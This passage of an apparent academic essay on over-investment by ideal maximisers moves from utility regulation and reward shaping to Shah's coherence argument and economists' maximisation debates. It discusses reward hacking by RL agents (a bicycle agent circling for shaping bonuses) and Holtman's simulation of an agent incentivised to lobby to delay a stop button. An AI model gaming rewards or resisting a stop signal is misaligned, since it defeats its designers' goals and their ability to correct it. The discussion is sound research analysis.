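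A firm can also meet the limit by "gold plating": paying too much for capital or buying capital that does little or nothing. The firm in the example could keep its unregulated output and buy 60 of useless equipment, lowering its return from 16 to 10 per cent. But its profit would then be only 3.2, so it prefers productive equipment. Gold plating becomes more attractive when selling more output would reduce revenue.

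Averch and Johnson also saw that the firm might expand into other regulated markets at a loss. Suppose a new market needs 100 of capital and earns 7.5 on it, 0.5 less than the cost of that capital. If the regulator applies the 10 per cent limit to the whole business, the new capital entitles the firm to earn 10 more. The firm earns 7.5 of this in the new market and can earn the other 2.5 by raising prices in its original market. Overall it gains 2, and it may drive out a competitor that could have served the new market more cheaply.

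### Evidence from power companies

The model describes a profit-maximising firm under a simple rule. Real regulation makes excess capital less attractive than it is in the model. Regulators can audit investments and refuse to count wasteful ones. They also take time to approve new prices, and until they do, the firm keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs.

Economists disagreed about whether the effect occurred in American power companies. Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, compared a cross-section of power plants and reported that the data strongly confirmed the effect. *Has the Averch-Johnson Effect Been Empirically Verified?*, a Caltech paper, criticised three studies that claimed to confirm it and, using a modified version of an earlier method, found no evidence of a bias towards capital. McKay (1978) took up the same question in the first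 chapter of a doctoral thesis and mentioned a published study that claimed to reject the effect.

Power plants differ in type, and choosing a type is part of deciding how much capital to use. Researchers may therefore miss some of the excess if they compare only similar plants, or mistake ordinary differences in technology for excess if they compare different ones. *The Averch-Johnson Effect* concludes that the evidence broadly suggests a bias despite these problems. It also notes that regulated American firms made little use of higher prices at busy times, even though these would have reduced the capacity they needed. This fits the theory, but firms could have had other reasons for keeping their prices simple.

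### Paying an agent to make progress

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the agent may take a very long time to find it, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. This practice is called reward shaping.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that starts at the first of four positions in a row. It can move forwards or backwards, each move costs 1, and moving from the fourth position to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forwards along the row. Moving forwards now earns 2 and moving backwards still costs 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forwards and back.

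The bicycle earns 106 if it goes straight to the goal, and 1,106 if it first goes forwards and back a thousand times. Without a deadline there is no best time to stop, so this agent is in the same position as the owner of EverBetter Wine.

Suppose instead that the agent gives each move slightly less weight than the one before, which is the usual way to keep the total finite. Each move's weight is the previous move's weight multiplied by a discount factor, $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth about 103 and going back and forth for ever is worth about 51, so the agent goes to the goal. But if $\gamma$ is 0.999, going straight there is worth about 106 and going back and forth is worth about 501, so the agent never reaches the goal. A designer who tested the agent only with $\gamma$ at 0.99 would not see this problem.

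Something similar happened when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). At first, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. As Klassen recounts, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The researchers recognised that their reward function had encouraged this.

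Being close to the goal is a kind of instrumental capacity, since it is useful only to an agent that goes on to arrive. A circling agent repeatedly gains this capacity and then gives it up. Every circle wastes moves as far as the designer's goal is concerned, but the agent gets more reward from circling than from any other part of the journey.

### Bonuses that cancel out

The obvious remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. If the bicycle gains 3 for every move forwards and loses 3 for every move backwards, the bonus cancels out when it goes forwards and back. The agent still loses 1 for each move, so it has no reason to circle.

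Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this idea. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might represent how close it is to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They proved that adding such a bonus doesn't change which policies (rules for what to do in each state) are optimal. An ideal agent that maximised the new reward would therefore also maximise the old one.

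The proof is easiest to see by adding up the bonuses along a path. Over $T$ moves, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. If the task never ends, with $\gamma < 1$ and bounded potentials, the last term shrinks to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore changes the value of every plan by the same amount, so it can't change which plan is best.

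The $\gamma$ in the formula is necessary. Suppose two neighbouring positions have potentials of 0 and 3, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the added reward were just the difference in potential, the agent would gain 3 for moving forwards and lose 3 for moving back. But the loss would come one move later, so it would count for only 2.7, and each round trip would gain the agent 0.3. With the correct formula, the agent gains 2.7 for moving forwards and loses 3 one move later, which also counts for 2.7, so the two cancel.

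The same method would repair the bonus for building, which the designer mistakenly never took back. The designer could still give the factory's agent 6 for each period of building, as long as the designer subtracted 6 for each unit of added production rate when the factory closed. The bonuses and deductions would then add up to zero for every plan, and the agent would again build for five periods. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of notes on the theory, includes this kind of final adjustment in its version for tasks of fixed length.

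The notes trace the mathematics to work by Porteus in 1975, well before it became known in reinforcement learning. They also show that the result applies to imperfect policies. If a policy scores 5 below the best one on the new reward, it also scores 5 below the best one on the old reward. An agent that comes close to maximising the new reward therefore gives up little of the old one.

### Choosing the potential

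Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but some are much more useful than others. Klassen points out that learning would be easy if the potential of each state were the most reward the agent could expect from there. On the bicycle's original row, without discounting, these values are 97, 98, 99 and 100, and the goal itself has a value of 0 because nothing more happens there. With these potentials, moving forwards gives a total reward of −1 + 1 = 0 and moving backwards gives −1 − 1 = −2, so even an agent that looked only one move ahead would go straight to the goal.

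Tarsney values positions in his decision trees in the same way. But a designer who already knew these values would have little need to train the agent. In practice, the designer has to estimate them. For an agent moving around a grid, Klassen describes an estimate based on the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 because a move succeeds only about 80 per cent of the time.

A poor estimate may slow learning, but it won't change the best policy. A good estimate also can't fix a bad objective. If the original reward already gave the factory's agent an incentive to over-build, adding a bonus of this form would leave the over-building unchanged.

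### Are other bonuses safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus not based on potentials may lead the agent to a worse policy, unless the designer can assume something more about the task. Such a bonus doesn't always do harm. Suppose the bicycle gets 0.5 instead of 3 for each move forwards, with no penalty for moving back. If each move costs 1, going forwards and back loses 1.5, so the agent doesn't do it. If each move cost only 0.1, the agent would gain 0.3 each time it went forwards and back.

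"Safe" therefore means safe whatever the original reward and whatever the effects of the agent's actions. A designer who knows the task well may not need to meet such a demanding standard. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) examines how much the designer would have to know. Even if the designer knows that some moves are impossible, but not what the actions otherwise do, only bonuses based on potentials are sure to preserve the best policies, as long as the agent might be able to control which of the remaining possible states it reaches next.

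Their result helps explain why a bonus can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. If the bicycle were on a one-way road and couldn't go back, a bonus of 3 for each move forwards would be the difference between successive potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. If the bicycle can turn round, no set of potentials fits the same bonus, because the bicycle could go forwards and back and earn a bonus of 3 for ending where it began.

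### An improvement that the agent never uses

In the bicycle's case, the designer didn't foresee what the reward would encourage. In a simulation from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), the designer accepts some over-investment to get something else. The agent runs a car factory, and people will eventually press a button to tell it to stop making petrol cars. Each petrol car is worth 2 to the agent before they press the button and −2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1.

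An ordinary maximiser would want to delay the button press, and Holtman's agent can use some of its production capacity to lobby for a delay. Holtman removes this incentive by adding a correction to the agent's utility function. When people press the button, the correction makes up the difference between the utility the agent can now expect and what it could have expected if nobody had ever pressed it. The agent therefore gains nothing from delaying the press or bringing it forward.

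The side effect is that, until people press the button, the agent plans as if they never will. Holtman's agent knows that they will press it at the end of the sixth step. It normally makes 10 petrol cars per step, but it can give up one step of production to improve the assembly line, after which it can make 20 per step. Holtman varied the step at which this improvement was available. We can work out the number of petrol cars from the actions he reports.

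| Step at which the agent can improve the line | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol cars made before the button if it does | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Petrol cars made before the button if it doesn't | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The agent improves the line in all four cases. At step 3 or 4 this is a good investment, and at step 5 it makes no difference to the number of cars. At step 6 the agent gives up 10 cars for an improvement it will never use, because people press the button before the next step.

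The agent correctly predicts when this will happen. Its simulated world is simple enough for it to predict everything perfectly and find the best plan, so in that world it is an ideal maximiser. Improving the line at step 6 is the best choice by its utility function, because the correction gives it the utility of the cars it would have made on the improved line. Holtman suggests thinking of the correction as creating a virtual universe in which the agent gets to use the line.

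The same utility function also makes the agent invest too little. In another version, the agent can give up its third step of production to build a line that makes more electric cars. If the new line would make 20 electric cars per step instead of 10, the agent doesn't build it, because 20 electric cars are worth no more to it than the 10 petrol cars it makes now. But once people press the button, the line would produce an extra 10 electric cars per step, which would make up for the lost production in two steps and be a gain after that. The agent builds the line only in versions where the line would make 25 or more electric cars per step.

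### Ways of getting the objective wrong

Fourie reports a classification of ways a reward can fail to match what the designer wants. The first is misweighting, where the reward includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose the designer can sell the factory's added capacity when the factory closes, at a price worth 2 units of output for each unit of production rate. A bonus of 2 for each period of building would then be correct, and the agent should build for six periods. If the designer sets the bonus at 6 by mistake, the agent builds for eight periods. By the designer's goal, building for eight periods is worth 43, while building for six is worth 47.

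A reward can also measure the wrong property. A designer who wants a more productive factory might reward the agent for the amount it spends on machines, because spending is easy to record. The agent would have a reason to choose expensive machines over cheap ones that work equally well. Some gold plating by regulated firms has a similar cause, since the rules count what a firm paid for its capital and not how useful that capital is.

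In the last type, the reward measures the right property over too narrow a range. Suppose a company has several factories, and each period of building at one of them uses parts that would have produced 4 units elsewhere. An agent rewarded only for its own factory's output builds for five periods and makes 36 units, while the other factories lose 20. If it built for three periods, it would make 32 units and the others would lose only 12, so the company would gain 20 units instead of 16.

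An agent can also over-invest when the designer has written exactly the right reward. This can happen through goal misgeneralisation, which Fourie distinguishes from the failures above. The agent remains competent but pursues a goal other than the reward it was trained on. The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests may be an example. Judging an agent by its own utility means judging it by the utility it actually maximises, which may differ from the reward in its designer's code.

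### Misspecification or over-investment?

A natural objection is that none of these agents really over-invests. On this view, the factory's agent did exactly what its utility function rewarded, and only the designer made a mistake. Roff (2020) makes a similar point in *Expected Utilitarianism* about reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designer didn't intend. She argues that this isn't negative from the agent's perspective, since the agent has been told to maximise, and that it becomes negative only relative to an external value judgement, such as what the designer wanted.

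The objection is right about the fix. Better reasoning or evidence would help a planner who misjudges the value of an expansion, but the factory's agent needs a different objective. More computing power would only make it more reliable at finding the plan with eight periods of building. The objection is also right that these cases don't contradict the narrow claim, because the agents do choose the best plan by their own utility and credences.

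Misspecification is a fault in an objective, whereas over-investment is a fault in a plan, and either can occur without the other. A bonus based on potentials makes an agent's reward differ from what the designer cares about, but doesn't change the best plan. The same utility function makes Holtman's agent invest too little in electric cars and too much in petrol cars. A firm with exactly the right objective can still build too much if its credences are unreasonable. So we can't tell from misspecification alone whether an agent will invest too much, too little or the right amount.

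The word "misspecification" also fits some of the cases poorly. The regulated firm's owners want profit and the firm pursues it, so its objective is the one they intended. The excess comes from a rule that makes capital unusually profitable. Holtman deliberately wrote his utility function to stop the agent from lobbying. The useless improvement wastes 10 cars if we care only about making cars, but a designer who also cares about keeping control of the agent might think this a small loss.

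Almost any investment is excessive by somebody's goal, so it matters whose goal we use. A burglar would prefer a bank to spend less on its vault, but that gives the bank no reason to do so. The designer's goal is more relevant because the designer built the agent for a purpose and can change the agent if it fails to serve that purpose. But there may be more than one designer, and Fourie observes that an AI system may have different ends imposed on it at different levels, which can conflict. The company that trains a system may want it to gather as much information as possible from each task, while a customer wants only a quick answer, so a search that is too long for the customer could be too short for the company.

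### Two goals and two moments

A designer, like the agent, can judge an investment before or after the results are known. Suppose an agent chooses capacity for the firm that thinks demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The designer wants profit, but the agent's utility is profit plus 1 for each unit of capacity. Capacity effectively costs this agent 1 per unit instead of 2, so it builds 90 units where the designer would want 80. This lowers expected profit from 320 to 315, so the last 10 units are excessive by the designer's goal even before anyone knows demand.

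If demand turns out to be 95, the extra units pay off. The firm makes a profit of 720, compared with 640 if it had built only 80. This is luck, and doesn't show that the bonus was a good idea. If demand is 50, the profit is 320, and the firm could have made 400 by building only 50 units. The bonus caused only part of that shortfall, since building the 80 units the designer wanted would have made a profit of only 340.

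If the agent's beliefs also differ from the designer's, there is no single answer to how much of the excess comes from the agent's utility and how much from its beliefs, because the split depends on which we correct first. Suppose the designer shares the outside judge's view that demand will be between 0 and 50, and so would want only 40 units. If we first remove the agent's bonus, it cuts its capacity from 90 to 80, and correcting its credences then brings it down to 40, so the bonus accounts for 10 of the 50 excess units. If we correct the credences first, the agent cuts its capacity from 90 to 45, and removing the bonus accounts for only the last 5.

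The table gives an example of over-investment for each combination of goal and moment. Judgements made in advance use the agent's credences. An ideal maximiser can over-invest in every sense shown except the one in the first cell.

| | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's own utility** | An agent that wants only output builds for eight periods out of 11. It makes 27 units and could have made 36. | A firm that wants only profit builds 80 units, and demand turns out to be 50. It earns 340 and could have earned 400. |
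| **Designer's goal** | An agent with a bonus of 6 for each period of building also builds for eight periods. Its own utility is as high as possible, but the designer gets 27 units instead of 36. | An agent with a bonus of 1 for each unit of capacity builds 90 units, and demand turns out to be 50. The designer gets a profit of 320 and could have had 400. |

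## The argument that the claim is empty

Two of the agents that ran the 11-period factory spent eight periods building. One wanted only output, so it over-invested, while the other's utility function included a bonus for building that made eight periods its best plan. We can add an agent that wants only output but has misread the closing date and is certain that the factory will run for 17 periods. Building for eight periods is the best plan for a 17-period factory, so this agent doesn't over-invest by its own utility function and credences.

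Nobody could tell these agents apart by watching them, since they all build for eight periods and then produce for three. A sceptic might conclude that we can always describe an agent so that it never over-invests, and that the claim about ideal maximisers is therefore empty. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent's utility function is whatever function its behaviour maximises.
2. Any behaviour maximises some utility function.
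3. To over-invest is to act against one's own utility function.

Together they imply that nothing an agent does can count as over-investment. On this view, a person who starves in a house full of tinned food has only shown how much they value owning tins. The conclusion applies to careless and confused agents as well as ideal ones, so never over-investing would not distinguish an ideal maximiser from them.

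### A utility function for any behaviour

Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function may depend on anything at all. If every outcome has the same utility, every plan ties for best. A function that assigns utility 1 to the complete history that occurs and 0 to every other history makes the agent's actual behaviour the only best choice.

Suppose the factory's agent alternates between building and producing, starting with building. It makes only 20 units and spends the last period building capacity it can never use. There are $2^{11}$ = 2,048 possible sequences of building and producing. A utility function that gives 1 to this sequence and 0 to the other 2,047 makes alternating the best plan.

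Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, used this kind of function to criticise an inference about advanced AI. Coherence arguments aim to show that an agent that departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Some people inferred that a very capable AI system would pursue goals in the world. Shah replied that coherence arguments can't support this conclusion by themselves, because they don't exclude any behaviour. Whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains.

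To allow for chance events, Shah's version uses the agent's whole policy. At each step, the agent's utility from taking action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent gets the most it can at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway.

Such a function can be very different from an ordinary goal. For example, a robot whose motors follow a long list of random numbers does nothing but twitch. An agent that wanted to twitch as much as possible would guard against breaking down and might stock up on spare parts. The robot does neither, so it under-invests if its goal is taken to be twitching, but it invests exactly the right amount according to the function built from its own policy.

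The formula needs adjusting if an agent can affect how long it runs. Suppose the robot could pause for one step to make a repair that would let it run for another thousand steps. It would lose 1 and gain 1,000, so following the list would no longer be best. To prevent this, the function has to give the agent nothing after it first departs from the policy.

### Ordinary goals with strange beliefs

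The sceptic can make this argument without attributing strange goals to the agent. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, considers an analyst who sees everything an agent does but knows nothing about its payoffs or beliefs. He proves that any sequence of actions is then consistent with some agent that maximises expected utility.

In his example, a person chooses each day whether to carry an umbrella. Their utility is 1 if they carry it in the rain or leave it at home in the sun, and 0 otherwise. The analyst supposes that they gave rain a probability of 3/4 on the days they carry it, and sun a probability of 3/4 on the days they leave it. If they care only about the present day, each choice has an expected utility of 3/4, compared with 1/4 for the alternative.

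This does not depend on the actual weather, so the person could carry the umbrella throughout a drought and leave it at home in every storm. Zambrano also shows that the daily beliefs can all come from a single prior over sequences of weather, so the person could be updating correctly all along.

We can excuse a firm with too much capacity in the same way. Suppose each unit of capacity costs 2 and earns 10 if the firm uses it. Demand has been 20 every year, but the firm keeps building 100 units. This is the best plan if the firm thinks demand each year has a 1/4 chance of being 100 and is otherwise 20, since each unit beyond the first 20 then earns 2.5 on average. If the firm is certain of those chances and thinks the years are independent, no run of low demand will change its plan.

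Zambrano describes his result as an extreme benchmark and says many researchers already knew it. Knowing something about the agent's beliefs may not be enough to rule out any sequence of choices. Suppose the person with the umbrella is sure that rain has a 60 per cent chance every day. If carrying the umbrella has a utility of 1 in rain and 0.6 in sun, and leaving it has a utility of 0.6 in rain and 1.2 in sun, both have an expected utility of 0.84. The person may do either on any day, so every sequence of choices still fits. But if the person is unsure how often it rains and has a prior that lets them learn, the actual weather increasingly determines what they believe. A fixed utility function then can't fit every sequence.

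An ideal agent's beliefs can also make it perform terribly, even when we know exactly what it values. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI maximises expected reward, using a prior that gives some weight to every environment a computer program could generate and more weight to those that shorter programs can generate. A program's length depends on the programming language, so there are many such priors.

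Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a computer can follow, some prior of this kind makes AIXI stick to it, as long as AIXI expects the policy to keep earning more than some small amount. The prior gives great weight to worlds in which any departure from the policy sends the agent to "hell", where it never earns any reward again. For example, an agent might earn 1 per period by mostly building and occasionally producing, when it could earn 10 by producing all the time. If it is 95 per cent sure that switching would lead to hell, it expects only 0.5 per period from switching, so it keeps mostly building and never learns that there is no hell.

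Unlike the firm that expects demand to reach 100, which ruled out the truth from the start, AIXI gives some credence to every computable world, including the one it is in. Yet it never collects the evidence that would correct its beliefs. So even if we know an agent's goal and that it is ideal, we can't say how much it will invest without knowing something about its credences.

### What else shows an agent's goal

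The premise that an agent's utility function is whatever its behaviour maximises assumes that only one function fits the behaviour, but several can. In the factory, building for eight periods maximises utility for any bonus between 5 and 7, and it also maximises a function that gives every outcome the same utility. Which other plans would be excessive depends on the function. A ninth period of building is too much if the bonus is 6, but no amount of building is excessive if every outcome has the same utility.

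We can also find out what an agent wants in other ways. Suppose someone tells the agents at the start that the factory will close after 11 periods. The one that had misread the date will now build for five periods, while the one with the bonus will still build for eight. An agent that had made an arithmetic mistake might correct it if someone showed it the output of each plan. The agents differ in these ways even if nobody tells them anything, so their utility functions are more than summaries of what they did in those 11 periods.

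The sceptic can reply that how an agent responds to information is also behaviour, and that Shah's function covers it. This is true, but to write the function down we must already know everything the agent would do, so the function only repeats what we know. By contrast, we can predict what the agent will do from its beliefs and the description "it wants output". That description is also equally short whether the factory runs for 11 periods or 101, whereas a function that picks out one sequence of 101 actions has to specify 101 separate choices.

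Most replies to Shah accept the construction but dispute how much it matters. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments still give some reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed.

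Training may also make agents likely to behave as if they care about outcomes. If developers reward agents for what they have achieved by the end of a long task, an agent that runs in circles will score badly, even if running in circles maximises some utility function. But this is a prediction about how people train AI systems and what the training produces. It doesn't follow from the mathematics of expected utility, which was Shah's point.

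### One function for many choices

A utility function that fits one history may not help explain anything else. Suppose a fault forces the alternating agent to produce in the first period instead of building. The agent can no longer reach its favoured history, and every remaining history has a utility of 0, so the function gives it no reason to prefer any action in the remaining ten periods. If the agent still builds and produces in some sensible order, we need a function that ranks the remaining histories to explain why.

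The agent that built for eight periods out of 11 might next run a factory for 21. If it has a bonus of between 5 and 7 for each period of building, it should build for 13 periods. If it wants only output, it should build for ten. If it does build for ten, no fixed bonus explains both runs, and the simplest explanation may be that it wants output and made a mistake the first time.

So if a utility function may depend only on certain things, such as output and periods of building, not every behaviour maximises one. The sceptic can fairly ask who decides what the function may depend on. Ruling out history altogether would be too strict. Gallow's agent wants its milk as soon as possible, so it cares when the milk arrives, and a hiker may care about the route as well as the summit. We need evidence about an agent to decide which features matter to it.

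The premise that over-investing means acting against one's own utility function holds for the narrow claim, but it leaves out the other standards. For example, the designer of the agent with the bonus gets less output than the factory could have made, whatever utility function we attribute to the agent.

Whether investment can still be excessive in hindsight depends on how we explain the behaviour. Suppose we explain why the firm always builds 100 units by appealing to its beliefs, and take it to want profit. When demand is 20, it earns nothing but could have earned 160 by building 20 units, so it over-invested in hindsight. But if we instead explain the behaviour by giving the firm a utility of 1 for the history that occurs and 0 for any other, it could not have done better even in hindsight.

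### Three sentences that are easy to confuse

The argument seems more powerful than it is because we can easily confuse three sentences:

- A maximiser of $U$ takes no option that is worse by $U$ than another available one.
- This agent maximises something.
- This agent maximises $U$, where we have said what $U$ is.

By definition, a maximiser of $U$ never chooses an option that is worse by $U$ than another available one. The narrow claim about over-investment follows almost immediately. Because that claim is true of every possible maximiser, we can't use it to determine whether any particular machine is one.

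"This agent maximises something" is about a particular agent, but it excludes very little. If we know only this, we can infer only that the agent never takes an option that is worse by some unspecified function. The sceptic is right that this gives us no reason to expect a small factory rather than a large one.

The claim "this agent maximises output" can be false. The alternating agent makes 20 units when it could have made 36, so if it knows how the factory works, it does not maximise output. If an agent does maximise output and knows how the factory works, we can predict that it will build for five periods. This prediction relies on the definition, but it could be wrong because we might be mistaken about the agent.

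### Boland and his critics

Economists have argued for decades about the status of the claim that an agent maximises something. Lawrence Boland's 1981 article *On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis* answered critics of the standard assumption that people and firms maximise. One of these critics, Herbert Simon, thought that people "satisfice", settling for an option that is good enough. Another, George Shackle, thought maximising was impossible because nobody could have all the necessary knowledge.

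Boland (1992) restates the answer in *Principles of economics*. In reply to Shackle, he points out that a consumer can maximise without true knowledge, as long as they believe their own theory of what would be best. He adds that people who satisfice because more information would cost too much are minimising costs, which is another form of maximising.

His main argument concerns the logical form of the hypothesis, which he states as "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize." We can't prove this true, because we can't examine every decision-maker. We can't prove it false either, because if a critic produces a consumer who seems to maximise nothing, a defender can ask how the critic knows that there isn't *something* the consumer maximises.

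Boland denies that this makes the hypothesis a tautology. A tautology, such as "I am here or I am not here", is true because of its form, and we can't conceive of its being false, whereas we can conceive of a person who maximises nothing. Boland calls the hypothesis metaphysical instead, meaning that economists have chosen not to question it while they use it to explain other things. On his view it could be false, although nobody could show that it was.

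Bruce Caldwell agreed in 1983 that the hypothesis was untestable, but for another reason. According to *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999), he objected that the hypothesis doesn't specify what people maximise. The claim that everyone maximises "glitch" would be untestable in the same way if nobody knew what glitch was. He added that if a person's choices seem inconsistent, a defender can always say that the person's preferences or information have changed.

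Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, argued that Boland had the logic wrong. He borrowed an example from Simon about two measured quantities, $x$ and $y$. Suppose someone claims that there is a number $k$ such that $y = kx$ in every observation. There are infinitely many possible values of $k$, but two observations can refute the claim. If $y$ is 2 when $x$ is 1, and 5 when $x$ is 2, no single $k$ fits both. The claim becomes irrefutable only if $k$ can differ between observations.

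Utility functions work in the same way. Suppose a person would pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. They would end up with an apple and three pence less. If $V$ is a utility function over fruit that represents these preferences, it has to satisfy

$$V(\text{apple}) > V(\text{banana}) > V(\text{cherry}) > V(\text{apple}),$$

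which is impossible. The person's choices rule out every such function at once, so we don't have to test the functions one by one. A new function for each swap would fit, just as a new $k$ would.

In his book, Boland accepts that the hypothesis may become refutable if we add conditions to it, such as that preferences must be transitive, so that someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries also prefers apples to cherries. Mongin thinks transitivity is already part of the hypothesis, because it makes no sense to speak of maximising when preferences are circular. So part of the disagreement is about what the hypothesis means. Mongin is right that choices can refute it if "something" must be a single ranking of options that we can identify, but Boland is right that they can't if a defender may change the ranking or the options after each counterexample.

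Dasgupta and colleagues reject Boland's and Caldwell's arguments but still conclude that the hypothesis is untestable. To show that Boland's reasoning fails, they invent a claim of the same form, that everyone brought up in an ordinary environment breathed in their first year an air pollutant that makes people exposed to it completely bald by the age of 25. One such person over 25 with hair refutes the claim, however many pollutants there might be.

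Against Caldwell, they define a maximiser as an agent whose choices all fit a single ranking of its options. The ranking can be based on pleasure or profit, or result from a glitch. Such an agent must satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference: if it chooses one option when another is available, it never chooses the other when both are available. An agent that violated this axiom would not be a maximiser, even if its preferences or information had changed.

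The difficulty, in their view, is knowing what the options are. In an example based on the work of Amartya Sen, a guest at a party takes an apple when the tray has several apples and oranges, but takes an orange when there is only one apple left. These choices seem to violate the axiom, but the guest may see taking one of several apples and rudely taking the last one as different options, in which case the choices fit a single ranking. Any option has infinitely many features, so an observer who doesn't control the surroundings can never rule out every such explanation. For the same reason, the observer can't prove that an agent *is* a maximiser.

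They also show that rivals can make a maximiser's choices look inconsistent. In one of their games, a player chooses among strategies $a$, $b$ and $c$ and picks $a$ in equilibrium. If another strategy, $d$, replaces $c$, the player picks $b$, although $a$ is still available. The player's preferences are the same, but the new strategy changes what the rival does, which makes $b$ the better reply.

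But the problem of identifying the options supports the sceptic less than it first seems to. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that it is an example of the Duhem–Quine thesis, that we always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions. An economist can protect a ranking by redescribing the apples, just as an astronomer can protect a theory by blaming the telescope. This doesn't make astronomy empty, and we can reject an explanation that needs a new ad hoc assumption for every observation even if no single observation refutes it.

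### Stigler and Leibenstein on wasteful firms

The closest historical parallel to the dispute about over-investment is an argument over whether firms that maximise can be wasteful. Frantz (2018) explains in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency* that economists in the 1960s usually assumed that a market could be inefficient but that each firm in it produced at the lowest possible cost. Leibenstein (1966) challenged this assumption and distinguished market inefficiency from "X-inefficiency", or waste inside a firm.

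Leibenstein later summarised the case in *This Week's Citation Classic*, writing that X-inefficiency was sometimes as much as 30 times greater than the inefficiency of markets. He said it arose because employment contracts are incomplete, people can choose how hard to work, and firms don't always maximise profit. According to Perelman's *Retrospectives* (2011), Leibenstein thought firms were unlikely to use their resources efficiently without strong competition.

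One of Leibenstein's best examples is a pair of Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For many years, one had nearly twice the labour productivity of the other. Then the less productive refinery got new managers and improved dramatically with the same workforce. If its owners had wanted profit, it is hard to see how they had been maximising it before.

George Stigler, the best known of Leibenstein's critics, argued in 1976 that people who work harder to produce more give up something else, such as leisure or an easier life. A firm with slow workers makes less oil but provides more leisure, so it is a mistake to count only the oil. Getting people to work harder also takes resources, since someone has to supervise them or negotiate better contracts. On this view, calling something waste implies that somebody has failed to maximise, and economists had no theory of such failures.

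Suppose a plant keeps idle equipment that costs 30 a year because its manager dislikes reorganising. If the owner would have to spend 40 a year on supervision to change this, keeping the idle equipment is the best available choice. An engineer who calls the equipment excessive is comparing the plant with one whose manager needs no supervision, which the owner doesn't have. This is the strongest form of Stigler's argument, and it relies on the same point about alternatives as the example of the factory whose agent didn't know a better building method.

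Now suppose supervision would cost only 10, and the owner still does nothing. The owner is giving up 20 a year. If the owner wants only profit and knows these figures, the owner is over-investing in equipment. A defender of Stigler can still say that the owner values a quiet life at 20 or more. That may be true, but if the only evidence is that the owner did nothing, the defender has adopted the sceptic's premise that people want whatever their behaviour maximises.

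In much of the dispute, Leibenstein and Stigler were addressing different questions. Leibenstein denied that firms maximise profit, and Stigler defended the idea that the people in them maximise something, so both could be right. Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, describes the two men as largely talking at cross purposes and warns that economic debate can become fruitless when people can't agree on definitions.

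Leibenstein and Stigler also had little evidence that could settle the matter. Perelman called the evidence in Leibenstein's 1966 article "spotty". Frantz questioned this criticism in a letter to the journal that had published it, but he agreed that Leibenstein had published no original empirical studies of X-efficiency and that Stigler had presented no evidence against it. The refineries are good evidence that productivity can differ greatly and for a long time without differences in the workforce. They are weaker evidence that anyone failed to maximise, because we don't know what it would have cost to find and install better managers sooner.

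Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, reported that Stigler regarded X-efficiency as an illusion and attributed the apparent waste partly to ignorance. Whether this is a good defence depends on what it would have cost to learn more, as it did for the firm that could have paid for a survey of demand.

Stigler's approach doesn't have to be empty. An economist could say in advance that managers will accept lower profits in return for shorter hours, and then check whether managers work less at firms with more idle equipment. If they worked just as long, that would be evidence against the explanation. The approach becomes empty only if the economist then proposes another hidden benefit, and would keep doing so whatever the evidence.

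## When the claim can be tested

Once an economist commits to the claim that a firm wants profit, the firm's behaviour can disprove that claim, even if nobody knows what the firm believed when it acted.

De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, work out when the claim can be tested. They consider an analyst who knows an agent's utility function and watches the agent act over several periods, but doesn't know the agent's prior or what it learned along the way. A sequence of actions is rationalisable if an ideal maximiser with some prior and some flow of information could have chosen it.

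### An investment that loses in every state

In the paper's first example, a chief executive can invest 1 in a project and then either withdraw or invest another 1. If the executive invests both times, the project returns 4 in a good state and nothing in a bad one.

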